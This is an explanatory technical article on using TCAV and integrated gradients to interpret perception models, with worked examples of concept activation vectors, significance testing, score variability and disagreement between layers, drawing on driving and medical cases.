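# TCAV and Integrated Gradients as Tools for Interpreting Perception Models

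## What is a perception model, and what would explain it?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) and integrated gradients (IG), both introduced in 2017, are methods for explaining what a neural network computes. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program gives acceptable answers on example data. A person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights, which is why methods like these are in demand.

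In many applications, such as in cars and hospitals, a network turns raw input (pixels, sound or text) into labels, scores or statements that other programs act on. That network is the perception component, everything that uses its output is the wider system, and the outputs passed between them are the interface. Researchers often use TCAV and IG to explain the perception component's outputs without including the wider system. It is an open question whether these explanations stay useful once the component is back in its system.

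### A camera, a planner and the number between them

A car's camera might feed a network that outputs, for each frame, the probability that a pedestrian is in the lane ahead, say 0.88. A planner, the program that sets speed and path, brakes if that number exceeds a threshold, say 0.7. The interface between the network and the planner is this single number. The planner never receives the picture, so two frames that both score 0.88 lead to the same braking, even if one shows a woman with a bicycle and the other shows a poster of her.

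Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical driving system as a chain of modules: perception classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities, prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, planning computes a trajectory, and control turns it into steering and braking. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), the modules commonly exchange tracked objects, an occupancy grid (a map divided into cells, each marked free or occupied), or both. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that an object detector typically passes on only a bounding box and a class label, without the surrounding scene that could help later decisions.

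Explaining why a classifier chose a label may not explain what the whole system did next. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the crash. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched her class several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never chose "pedestrian". Each change of class erased her tracking history, so the path predictor kept starting again, mostly predicting that she would stay still or move along the neighbouring lane. The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and a rule meant to prevent false alarms then delayed braking for one second. An explanation of the classifier might show why it labelled the sensor data "bicycle", but not why the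 car failed to brake, because other code determined that. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of the car's operator, who was distracted by her phone, to monitor the road and the system.

Some newer cars have no such interface. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera input to steering with a single network, and Nebot and Berrio Perez think this design is becoming the dominant commercial strategy. Such a network has no defined point where perception ends. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design, in which an end-to-end system keeps a module for each sub-task inside one network, so it still makes sense to speak of a perception component.

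### Inside the network

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed rule (often replacing negative results with zero), and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is called its activation. A list of *m* numbers is also a point in a space of *m* dimensions, so people speak of directions inside a network. The last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final formula converts the logits into probabilities.

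Suppose a toy version of the camera network has a next-to-last layer that produces just three numbers, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and its pedestrian logit is 3a₁ − a₂. A frame with the activation (1, 1, 1) has a logit of 2. With a single yes-or-no class, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Equal increases in the logit do not produce equal increases in the probability. Raising the logit from 2 to 3 raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.95, while raising it from 6 to 7 adds less than 0.002.

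The gradient lists how fast the output changes when each input number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For the toy logit, it is (3, −1, 0). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the gradient plays the same role as the coefficients in a simple weighted sum. The toy logit is such a sum, so its gradient is the same for every activation. In a deep network, the gradient varies from input to input and accurately describes how the output changes only for small steps.

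A directional derivative is the rate at which a function's output changes when several of its inputs change at once in fixed proportions. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the gradient and a direction of length 1. The toy logit changes at a rate of 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8 along (0.8, 0.6, 0), so a step of 0.1 in that direction raises it by 0.18.

The last tool is the linear classifier, which sorts points into two groups with a flat boundary. It multiplies each of a point's coordinates by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights also define a direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing from one group towards the other. Researchers often train linear classifiers on the activations of a network with frozen weights to find out what information a layer holds. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) uses the standard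 name for these classifiers, linear probes.

### Three kinds of perception component

The camera network in the example would traditionally be a convolutional network. Its layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later layers combine these into textures and parts of objects. The network's final output is one logit for each class on a fixed list. The activation of a convolutional layer has a width, a height and one channel for each filter. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) flatten this activation into a single list, which has 100,352 entries for a grid of 14 by 14 with 512 channels.

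A vision-language model takes in both images and text. In a contrastive model, of which OpenAI's CLIP (2021) is the best known, one network turns the image into a vector, another turns a text into a vector, and the output is a score for how well the two match. Training raises the score of images with their own captions and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To find pedestrians, a user compares the frame with "a photo of a pedestrian" and "a photo of an empty road", so the user defines the classes by typing them. A generative model answers in words. It cuts image and text into small units, called tokens, and turns each into a vector, its embedding, before the layers process them (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*). A sentence has no gradient, so anyone using a gradient method must first pick a number to explain, such as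 the logit of "yes" as the first word of the answer.

A language model can also be a perception component if other software acts on the labels or facts it extracts from text. For example, it might turn a contract into the entry "notice period: 30 days", which a rule engine then checks. Natural language inference is a much-studied labelling task in which the model receives two sentences and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. The input features are words or pieces of words, which do not vary continuously, so gradient methods work on their embeddings instead.

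### What would count as an explanation

An engineer who asks why a frame scored 0.88 may want to know about that frame or about pedestrians in general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes why a model made one particular decision from how it solves a whole class of problems. It is hard to work out the second from the first by hand. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures with saliency maps, images that show how much each pixel matters. The ears are brighter on one map than on the other, so the viewer has to judge how important ears are to the class "cat". Explanations of single inputs can even contradict each other within a class. But a measure of importance for the whole class may hold for most pedestrians and fail for the one in front of the car.

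An explanation can also be given in terms of either input features or concepts. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list with one contribution for each input feature, relative to a baseline input that represents missing information. For a camera frame, that means a number for every pixel. A single pixel means little by itself, so a person has to look at the pixels with high attributions and name what they show. A concept is a property that a person can name and illustrate with examples, such as "striped" or "crosswalk". Kim and colleagues describe two spaces, one with pixels and activations as its axes and one with human concepts, and treat an interpretation as a map from the first to the second. But methods that use concepts find only what somebody thought to look for, as Sharkey and colleagues observe of probes in general.

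"Crosswalk" is a concept worth testing in the example. If most pedestrians in the training photographs stand on crosswalks, then crosswalks predict the label in the training data but not in general, which is called a spurious correlation. A network that relied on it could give a low score to someone crossing mid-block.

To test for this, the engineer might train a linear classifier to detect crosswalks from the network's activations. Suppose that in the toy network a₃ is 1 whenever there is a crosswalk and 0 otherwise. The classifier then succeeds every time with the direction (0, 0, 1). But the pedestrian logit is 3a₁ − a₂, so its directional derivative along (0, 0, 1) is zero. The crosswalk is encoded, meaning it can be read from the activations, but it is not used, because changing a₃ does not change the logit.

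This happens in trained networks too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small text networks on natural language inference, using 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense using the networks' sentence vectors. It was right 78 to 83 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy was hardly better, at 80 to 83 per cent, for networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of the tense information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 60 to 63 per cent.

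Those networks are tiny by present standards, but there is little reason to expect larger ones to carry less surplus information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews work on language models and concludes that their internal vectors are rich and redundant compared with their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step accesses. This matters for TCAV because its concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction of a linear classifier trained on activations. Sharkey and colleagues class it as a kind of probe. Learning a CAV can show at most that a concept is encoded, so TCAV also takes the derivative of the output along the CAV to test whether the network uses the concept.

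An explanation can also look right and be wrong. A heat map that highlights the outline of the pedestrian will satisfy almost everybody, even if the score came from the crosswalk. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a text classifier with a heat map that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the maps that looked better and make better decisions, even though the marked words had nothing to do with the classifier's computation. They argue that human approval measures plausibility and should play no part in tests of faithfulness. They also doubt that any method will be faithful on every input, so they propose measuring how faithful a method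 is instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

That degree is hard to measure. Researchers can inspect every multiplication in a network, but nobody can work out the reasons for an output from billions of them. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues against relying on the reasons a generative model gives when asked, because it finds that current training favours self-explanations that sound plausible over ones that are faithful.

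TCAV and IG are computed from the network's gradients, so they aren't designed to produce explanations that people find pleasing. IG starts from a single input, such as the frame that scored 0.88, and gives each pixel a share of the score to show which pixels moved it. TCAV tests whether the output depends on a concept that someone has illustrated with examples. It checks, across many images of a class, whether the logit rises along the concept's direction.

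## How does TCAV measure reliance on a concept?

An engineer who suspects that a pedestrian detector relies on crosswalks can test this with TCAV without retraining or changing the network. The engineer supplies pictures that illustrate the concept, random pictures for contrast, and pictures of the class under study. The result is a TCAV score between 0 and 1 for one concept, one class and one layer.

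### From pictures to a score

The engineer first collects pictures of crosswalks. "Crosswalk" doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, and the pictures don't have to come from its training data. Kim and colleagues learned some of their concepts from 30 pictures found with a search engine. The *TCAV Image* tutorial for Captum, a software library of explanation methods, uses 120 for each concept. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of pictures on three image networks and recommend at least 60.

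The engineer then runs the crosswalk pictures and the random pictures through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations there. The best layer depends on how abstract the concept is, so analysts often repeat the procedure at several layers.

Next, the engineer trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its accuracy on pictures held back from training shows whether the layer encodes the concept. If the accuracy is close to chance, the engineer has little reason to continue. Otherwise, the engineer scales the classifier's weight vector, which is normal to its boundary, to length 1 to get the CAV.

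Pedestrians come in only now. For each picture *x* labelled "pedestrian", the engineer computes the conceptual sensitivity, which is the directional derivative of the pedestrian logit along the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the picture's activation at the layer, h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the pedestrian logit, and v is the CAV. The gradient is taken with respect to the activation and not the pixels. The TCAV score is the share of these pictures with a positive sensitivity:

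TCAV score = (number of class pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of class pictures)

Pictures enter the count because of their label, whether or not the network classifies them correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose the layer produces only two numbers, a₁ and a₂. The crosswalk pictures have an average activation of (3, 2), and the random pictures have an average of (0, −2). The simplest way to get a CAV is to skip the classifier and subtract the random average from the crosswalk average. This gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the CAV, (0.6, 0.8).

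Let the pedestrian logit be a₁ × a₂. A small increase in a₁ raises this product at the rate a₂, and a small increase in a₂ raises it at the rate a₁, so the gradient is (a₂, a₁) and S = 0.6a₂ + 0.8a₁. Four pedestrian pictures then give these results:

| Activation | Gradient | S | Counted as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| (2, −3) | (−3, 2) | −0.2 | no |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | yes |
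| (−1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.4 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The mean sensitivity is 0.9.

The example uses a product because a weighted sum, such as the earlier toy logit 3a₁ − a₂, has the same gradient everywhere. Every picture would have the same sensitivity, and the score could only be 0 or 1. This also happens in real networks if the logit is just a weighted sum of the chosen layer's activations.

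The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their magnitudes. If the second picture had the activation (2, −30), its sensitivity would be −16.4 and the mean would drop from 0.9 to −3.15, but the score would still be 0.75. Dividing the logit by 1,000 would make every sensitivity 1,000 times smaller and also leave the score unchanged. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that one could use a measure that includes the magnitudes. But the mean sensitivity depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers, so a mean of 0.9 at one layer and 0.3 at another may differ only because of that scale. The share of positive signs doesn't depend on it. However, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that tiny errors in the CAV can flip the sign of a sensitivity close to zero.

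### What a score of 0.75 means

A score of 0.75 means that for three quarters of the pictures labelled "pedestrian", moving the picture's activation at this layer very slightly along the crosswalk CAV raises the pedestrian logit. It doesn't mean that crosswalks account for 75 per cent of the decision, or that three quarters of the pictures contain a crosswalk.

Schnoor and colleagues read a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral, and near 0 as mostly negative, but this reading can be wrong at 0 and 0.5. A concept that the network ignores can score 0, just like one that always lowers the logit, because a sensitivity of exactly zero doesn't count as positive. The crosswalk in the earlier toy network, which was encoded but not used, would score 0. A concept can score 0.5 if it strongly raises the logit for half the pictures and strongly lowers it for the other half.

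The score also doesn't measure the effect of a larger change in the activation. In the example, the logit of the second picture starts at 2 × (−3) = −6 and falls at first as the activation moves along the CAV. But after a step of length 1, the activation is (2.6, −2.2) and the logit has risen to −5.72. All four logits are higher after a step of that length, which is a fifth of the distance between the crosswalk average and the random average. A higher logit also doesn't always mean a higher probability. In a network with many classes, a step towards "striped" might raise the zebra logit a little and the tiger logit a lot, making "zebra" less probable.

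The derivative behind the score shows that a tiny change to the activation in the CAV's direction would change the logit. It doesn't show that painting a crosswalk on the road would do so, because a real crosswalk may change the activation in other ways too, and the shifted activation may not correspond to any possible picture. The CAV may also represent more than crosswalks. If most of the crosswalk pictures also show traffic lights, it will point partly towards traffic lights. A more direct test of whether crosswalks affect the logit would be to edit them out of the pedestrian pictures, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the logits.

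An engineer who wants to know about a single picture should look at its sensitivity rather than the score. The second picture's sensitivity, for example, is −0.2, while the other three are positive. Even a positive sensitivity doesn't show that the picture contains a crosswalk, since the derivative describes how the model's output would change if the activation became more crosswalk-like.

### Testing a score against chance

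Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random, and any CAV produces a score. A meaningless CAV can score close to 0 or 1, because if the pictures of a class have similar gradients, a random direction will raise the logit for nearly all of them or nearly none. One high score is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the concept. Over many random directions, the scores should average about 0.5.

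Kim and colleagues therefore keep the concept pictures, draw a new random set, train a new CAV and compute the score again, typically 500 times. They then apply a two-sided t-test, which checks whether the average of these scores differs from 0.5 in either direction by more than chance would explain:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. The TCAV paper also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. With the paper's two hypotheses, the common threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. The paper reports only the CAVs that pass. At one layer of an image classifier, for example, the test removed a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

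The test measures how consistent the scores are, not how strongly the concept influences the model. Suppose the scores average 0.52, which is almost neutral, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 500 runs, t is about 4.5 and the concept passes. With 10 runs, t is about 0.6 and the same concept fails. The number of runs therefore matters when reading a reported result, and people may use far fewer than 500. The short usage example in Kim and colleagues' released code sets the number of random experiments to 2, and the Captum tutorial draws 4 random sets.

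Another weakness is that every run uses the same concept pictures. If all 30 crosswalk pictures are sunny, all 500 CAVs will point partly towards sunshine, which may make the scores very consistent. Even a fixed set of 30 random pictures will differ slightly from the average picture. All its CAVs would share that difference, so the set could pass the test without illustrating any concept.

### Contrasting two concepts

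Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to have CAVs that point in similar directions, so they may not be distinguishable by their scores when each CAV is trained against random pictures. For such cases, Kim and colleagues use relative CAVs, training the classifier on pictures of one concept against pictures of the other instead of random pictures. To separate "striped" from both "dotted" and "meshed", they pool the dotted and meshed pictures into one contrasting set.

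Suppose the engineer wonders whether the network responds to crosswalks in particular or to any paint on the road, and collects pictures of lane arrows. Their average activation is (3, 5), and their direction against the random pictures is (3, 7). The sensitivities along this direction are positive for the first three pictures in the table and negative for the fourth, so lane arrows score 0.75, the same as crosswalks. The relative direction from arrows to crosswalks is (3, 2) − (3, 5) = (0, −3), which is (0, −1) when scaled to length 1. The sensitivities along it are −1, −2, −1 and 1, so the relative score is 0.25. For three of the four pictures, making the activation less like crosswalks and more like arrows would raise the pedestrian logit.

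A relative score only ranks the two concepts. Crosswalks could get a high relative score even if they lowered the logit, as long as arrows lowered it more.

### Which direction belongs to the concept?

The worked example used a difference of means, whereas Kim and colleagues used the normal of a trained classifier. The two directions can differ because the classifier is trained only to separate the two sets of pictures. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that the classifier's weights therefore also reflect "distractors", which are any variation in the activations unrelated to the concept.

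Adding some variation to the example shows this. Suppose that brighter pictures have a higher a₁ and a higher a₂, with or without a crosswalk. Within each set, let a₁ have a variance of 3, a₂ a variance of 3.25, and the two a covariance of 3, so they rise and fall almost together. If the activations in each set follow a normal distribution, the best linear classifier has weights equal to the inverse of this covariance matrix times the difference of means, which is (−3, 4), or (−0.6, 0.8) at length 1. The classifier subtracts a₁ from a₂ because this cancels most of the effect of brightness and makes crosswalks easier to detect. But this vector points towards a lower a₁, even though crosswalk pictures have a *higher* a₁ on average than random ones. With it, the sensitivities of the four pictures become −0.4, 3.4, 0.2 and −2.0, and the TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0.5, although the network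 and the pedestrian pictures haven't changed.

Scale causes a similar problem. If one entry of the activation becomes 1,000 times larger, so does the difference between the means in that entry. But Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression, a common linear classifier, then gives the entry a weight 1,000 times smaller, because a smaller weight now has the same effect. Rescaling the activations before training helps, but they note that people usually skip this step.

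Their alternative, the pattern-based CAV, uses linear regression to predict each entry of the activation from the concept label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activations. The regression slopes form the vector, and variation unrelated to the label has no effect on them on average. They show that when the label records only whether the concept is present or absent, the vector is exactly the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the pictures, concept and random, from the average activation of the concept pictures. This changes the vector's length but not its direction, so it gives the same CAV once scaled to length 1.

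Pahde and colleagues tested the idea by comparing CAVs with the concept's true direction. To find that direction, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without a printed timestamp, and took the difference between the two activations. They did this for three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image-recognition network. The pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction in every case, but the classifier separated the images better.

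They also measured the effect on TCAV scores, using drawings of birds in ten classes. Each class was defined by a single part, such as the wings or the beak, and all the other parts were random, so the network had to use the defining part. The score should therefore have been far from 0.5. With pattern-based CAVs, it was at one of the extremes, 0 or 1, for all three networks. Classifier-based CAVs did as well on one network and worse on the other two. This is good evidence that the choice of vector changes the scores, but the test is lenient because it counts a score of 0 as a success, even though that would mean the defining part counts against its own class. They also computed the score over images containing the concept, whereas Kim and colleagues use all the images of a class.

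In large networks, the two kinds of CAV are more alike than the toy example suggests. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the difference-of-means direction with the normal of a support vector machine, the usual classifier for CAVs, on seven image networks. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.81 and 0.90. In theory, the two directions coincide if both sets of activations are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction and the boundary depends on nearly all the pictures. The first condition is a strong assumption, but the second is realistic because a layer may produce hundreds of thousands of numbers for only 120 pictures. The difference of means was also 46 times faster to compute on average, and it changed less when the researchers drew new random pictures.

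The difference of means seems the better default for TCAV, since the sensitivity depends on the vector's direction. Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present in a picture, so it remains the right tool for checking that a layer encodes the concept. Neither vector can separate things that always occur together in the concept pictures, and Pahde and colleagues leave disentangling correlated concepts to future research.

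### Finding concepts automatically

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts nobody has thought to test by collecting candidates from the pictures of a class. It cuts each of 50 pictures into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and groups segments with similar activations. After removing outliers and groups that come from only a few pictures, it treats each remaining group as a concept and ranks the groups by TCAV score. In a test, 30 people spotted the odd one out among six images 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for hand-labelled ones, so the groups look coherent to people. For the class "basketball", the top concept was the players' jerseys, not the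 ball. The researchers then found jerseys in 48 of 50 training pictures, a spurious correlation that an engineer might never have suspected.

ACE only finds concepts that appear as patches of pixels, and it sometimes splits one concept into several, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea. A person still has to look at each group and decide what it shows. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) add in *ConEx* that generic segments can mix several features in one concept, and that filling the area around a segment with a plain colour creates artificial edges that affect the activations. Their method takes a list of text attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", so every concept has a name from the start. It then uses a segmentation model to find the attributes in the pictures and computes each CAV as a difference of means. But it keeps attributes partly according to how well they cover the object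 itself, so it would probably discard a crosswalk under a pedestrian's feet.

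## When can a TCAV score be trusted?

A TCAV score depends partly on the engineer's choices, such as which random pictures, layer and source of concept pictures to use. If another reasonable choice would have reversed the result, the score is poor evidence about the network. Even if no such choice would change the result, the score can mislead, because the concept may only be correlated with what the network uses.

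### Variation between random sets

Two engineers who use the same network and crosswalk pictures, but different random pictures, will get different CAVs and perhaps different scores. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly this variation shrinks as the number of random pictures, N, grows while the concept pictures stay fixed. They measure the variability of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its entries. For logistic regression, they prove that this sum falls in proportion to 1/N once N is large, so ten times as many random pictures cut the variance to a tenth. The proof assumes, among other things, that the CAV settles on a fixed direction as N grows. They reach the same rate for support vector machines and for the difference of means. The variance of a single picture's sensitivity also falls at this rate.

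Wenkmann and Garreau measured how the variance of CAVs and TCAV scores changes with the number of random examples, N, which they varied between 10 and 300. They computed 50 CAVs at each size and repeated the procedure ten times, using networks that process images, tables and text, and two vision-language models, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N in every setting, but the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same in most of them. They attribute the score's persistent variance to images whose sensitivity is zero or close to it.

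The earlier worked example, where the sensitivity was 0.6a₂ + 0.8a₁, shows how this happens. Suppose the engineer adds a fifth pedestrian picture with the activation (3, −4). Its sensitivity is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so the slightest error in the CAV makes it positive or negative. The score then jumps between 0.6 and 0.8 from one run to the next, however many random pictures the engineer uses. If a picture's sensitivity is close to zero but not exactly zero, its sign will settle with enough random pictures, but that may be more than anyone would collect.

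If the engineer divides the random pictures among s runs and averages the scores, the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs with a modest number of pictures each. For people who need a stable CAV rather than a stable score, for example to steer a network, they recommend using all the pictures in one difference of means. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, also found the difference of means steadier than a support vector machine, with a lower average standard deviation of TCAV scores in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset.

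Schnoor and colleagues argue against dividing the pictures and change the score instead. Standard TCAV counts a picture with sensitivity S as either 1 or 0, while α-TCAV counts it as Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so a picture with a sensitivity near zero counts as about half. The parameter α sets how steep the rise is. With a very large α, the score is the same as in standard TCAV, and with a very small α, every picture counts as 0.5.

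Their analysis starts from one picture with a true sensitivity μ. The computed sensitivity varies around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√N, where N is now the number of pictures behind the CAV. If μ is positive, the computed sign is right with probability Φ(√N μ/σ). Dividing the pictures into s sets of n makes each CAV noisier and lowers this probability to Φ(√n μ/σ). Averaging the scores from these sets reduces the variance, but the noisier CAVs pull the expected score towards 0.5.

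Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of α. The first, α* = √(N/(s − 1))/σ, gives the same expected score as averaging over s runs, and they prove that its variance is never larger than that of averaging. With the second, α† = √N/σ, the count becomes the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the computed sensitivity and no prior reason to expect either sign. The table applies their formulas to a picture whose true sensitivity is positive, so a perfect method would always return 1. That sensitivity equals one standard deviation of the noise when a single CAV uses all the pictures.

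| Method | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TCAV, one CAV from all pictures | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Standard TCAV, average over four CAVs | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| α-TCAV with α* (matched to four CAVs) | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| α-TCAV with α† | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The noise differs from picture to picture, so for a whole class the method divides each sensitivity by its own standard deviation before applying Φ. The tests used bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the CAV in each setting. The α* version had the lowest variance of the four methods. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affects how certain a borderline result looks.

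One recommendation is to compute a single CAV from all available pictures. The usual t-test can't then be used, because it needs many scores and a single CAV produces only one. The score's uncertainty has to be calculated from an estimate of how the CAV's entries vary together.

An engineer who uses standard TCAV should average the score over many runs. Each run can use a large set of random pictures, since these are usually easy to get. The engineer can skip the repeated runs when using α-TCAV.

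### Disagreement between layers

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether the CAVs of one concept in two layers can mean the same thing to the network. Let f be the part of the network between the layers, a the activation at the earlier one, and v and w the two CAVs. They call the CAVs consistent if adding v at the earlier layer has the same effect as adding w at the later one, for every input:

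f(a + v) = f(a) + w

They prove that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v, a form that a trained network is very unlikely to have. They also searched for a counterexample in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, by adjusting w to fit the previous layer's "striped" CAV as closely as possible. The fit was still not exact, although the ordinary CAVs matched each other better than random vectors did.

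TCAV scores for the same concept can also differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of simple coloured shapes in which they control what determines each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the CAVs for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer. In ResNet-50, the scores at a late layer suggested that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while the scores at earlier layers showed no such sensitivity.

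To find out how common this is, they counted the layers in which a concept scored higher than random CAVs did. They converted the count into a number that is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50. The layers split evenly in only 5.5 per cent of cases for Elements and 2.1 per cent for ResNet-50. But the number was 0.5 or less in 23 and 14 per cent of cases, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest.

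Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept. An early layer might respond to any fine parallel lines and a late one only to stripes on fur. In that case both scores could be right, because they would measure different things.

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, treat the disagreement between layers as a fault to remove. They compress a concept's CAVs from all layers to the same length, align them and merge them into one global vector. They then translate this vector back into each layer and compute TCAV scores as usual. The network that merges the CAVs is trained to minimise the variance of the scores across layers, so agreement between the resulting scores isn't evidence that they are correct. A vector that scored 0.5 at every layer would satisfy this goal perfectly, so the training also needs a second term that keeps the translated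 vectors close to the original CAVs. He and colleagues also regard high scores for "dotted" and "zigzagged" in the class "zebra" as errors to suppress. That assumes the network recognises zebras the way people do, which TCAV is meant to test.

Aslam and colleagues propose using only the penultimate layer. In most image classifiers the logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so, as described earlier, a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. The engineer can get the score from the sign of the dot product of the weights and the CAV, without any pedestrian pictures. This saves computing time, but the score contains no information about how pedestrian pictures differ from one another.

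To justify the shortcut, they compared the penultimate layer with the five layers before it, using 28 concepts on four networks. They measured agreement as 1 minus the average difference between the two layers' scores. It was mostly above 0.75 for the nearest four layers. This is a modest result, because an earlier layer that always scored a neutral 0.5 would still have an agreement of 0.5 with a penultimate layer that always scored 0 or 1. With difference-of-means CAVs, agreement sometimes dropped severely, to 0.20 for one network on photographs of celebrities, at the layer directly before the penultimate one, and to 0.24 for ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, five layers back. They recommend using a support vector machine instead for ordinary photographs, because it gave higher agreement there.

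A medical example from Nicolson and colleagues suggests that scores may be wrong even when they agree across layers. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed CAVs for clinical features such as irregular streaks. With random pictures for contrast, the CAVs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Using pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60 to 75 per cent, but the CAVs then related to each other in odd ways. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures resembled only the CAV for irregular vascular structures, its opposite. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores. Yet for many of the clinical features, the scores agreed across layers with either contrast set, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect.

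Every layer processes the same pictures, so if the concept pictures differ from the contrast pictures in some irrelevant way, that difference can shape the CAV at every layer. Agreement between layers shows that a result doesn't depend on the choice of layer, but the CAV may still represent something other than the concept it is named after.

### Entangled concepts and fixed positions

Some concepts are hard to separate because the network has learned them together. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, every triangle was red and no other shape was. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related in the first network and slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other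 as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

Even the slight similarity changed the TCAV scores. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, and in the first network only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" scored high too. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably didn't use the colour. However, perfect accuracy shows only that the network doesn't need red. Red could still raise the logit a little, since it is good evidence of a triangle in this dataset. Recolouring the triangles and comparing the logits would show whether it does.

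Mutually exclusive concepts are entangled in the opposite way. Each shape in Elements has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions. A CAV labelled "red" therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green", so its TCAV score reflects all three.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. If all the crosswalk pictures show the crosswalk at the bottom, the CAV may represent "crosswalk at the bottom" rather than crosswalks in general. To show this dependence in a convolutional network, Nicolson and colleagues reshape the CAV to match the layer's grid and compute its length at each position. Positions where the length is near zero contribute almost nothing to the score.

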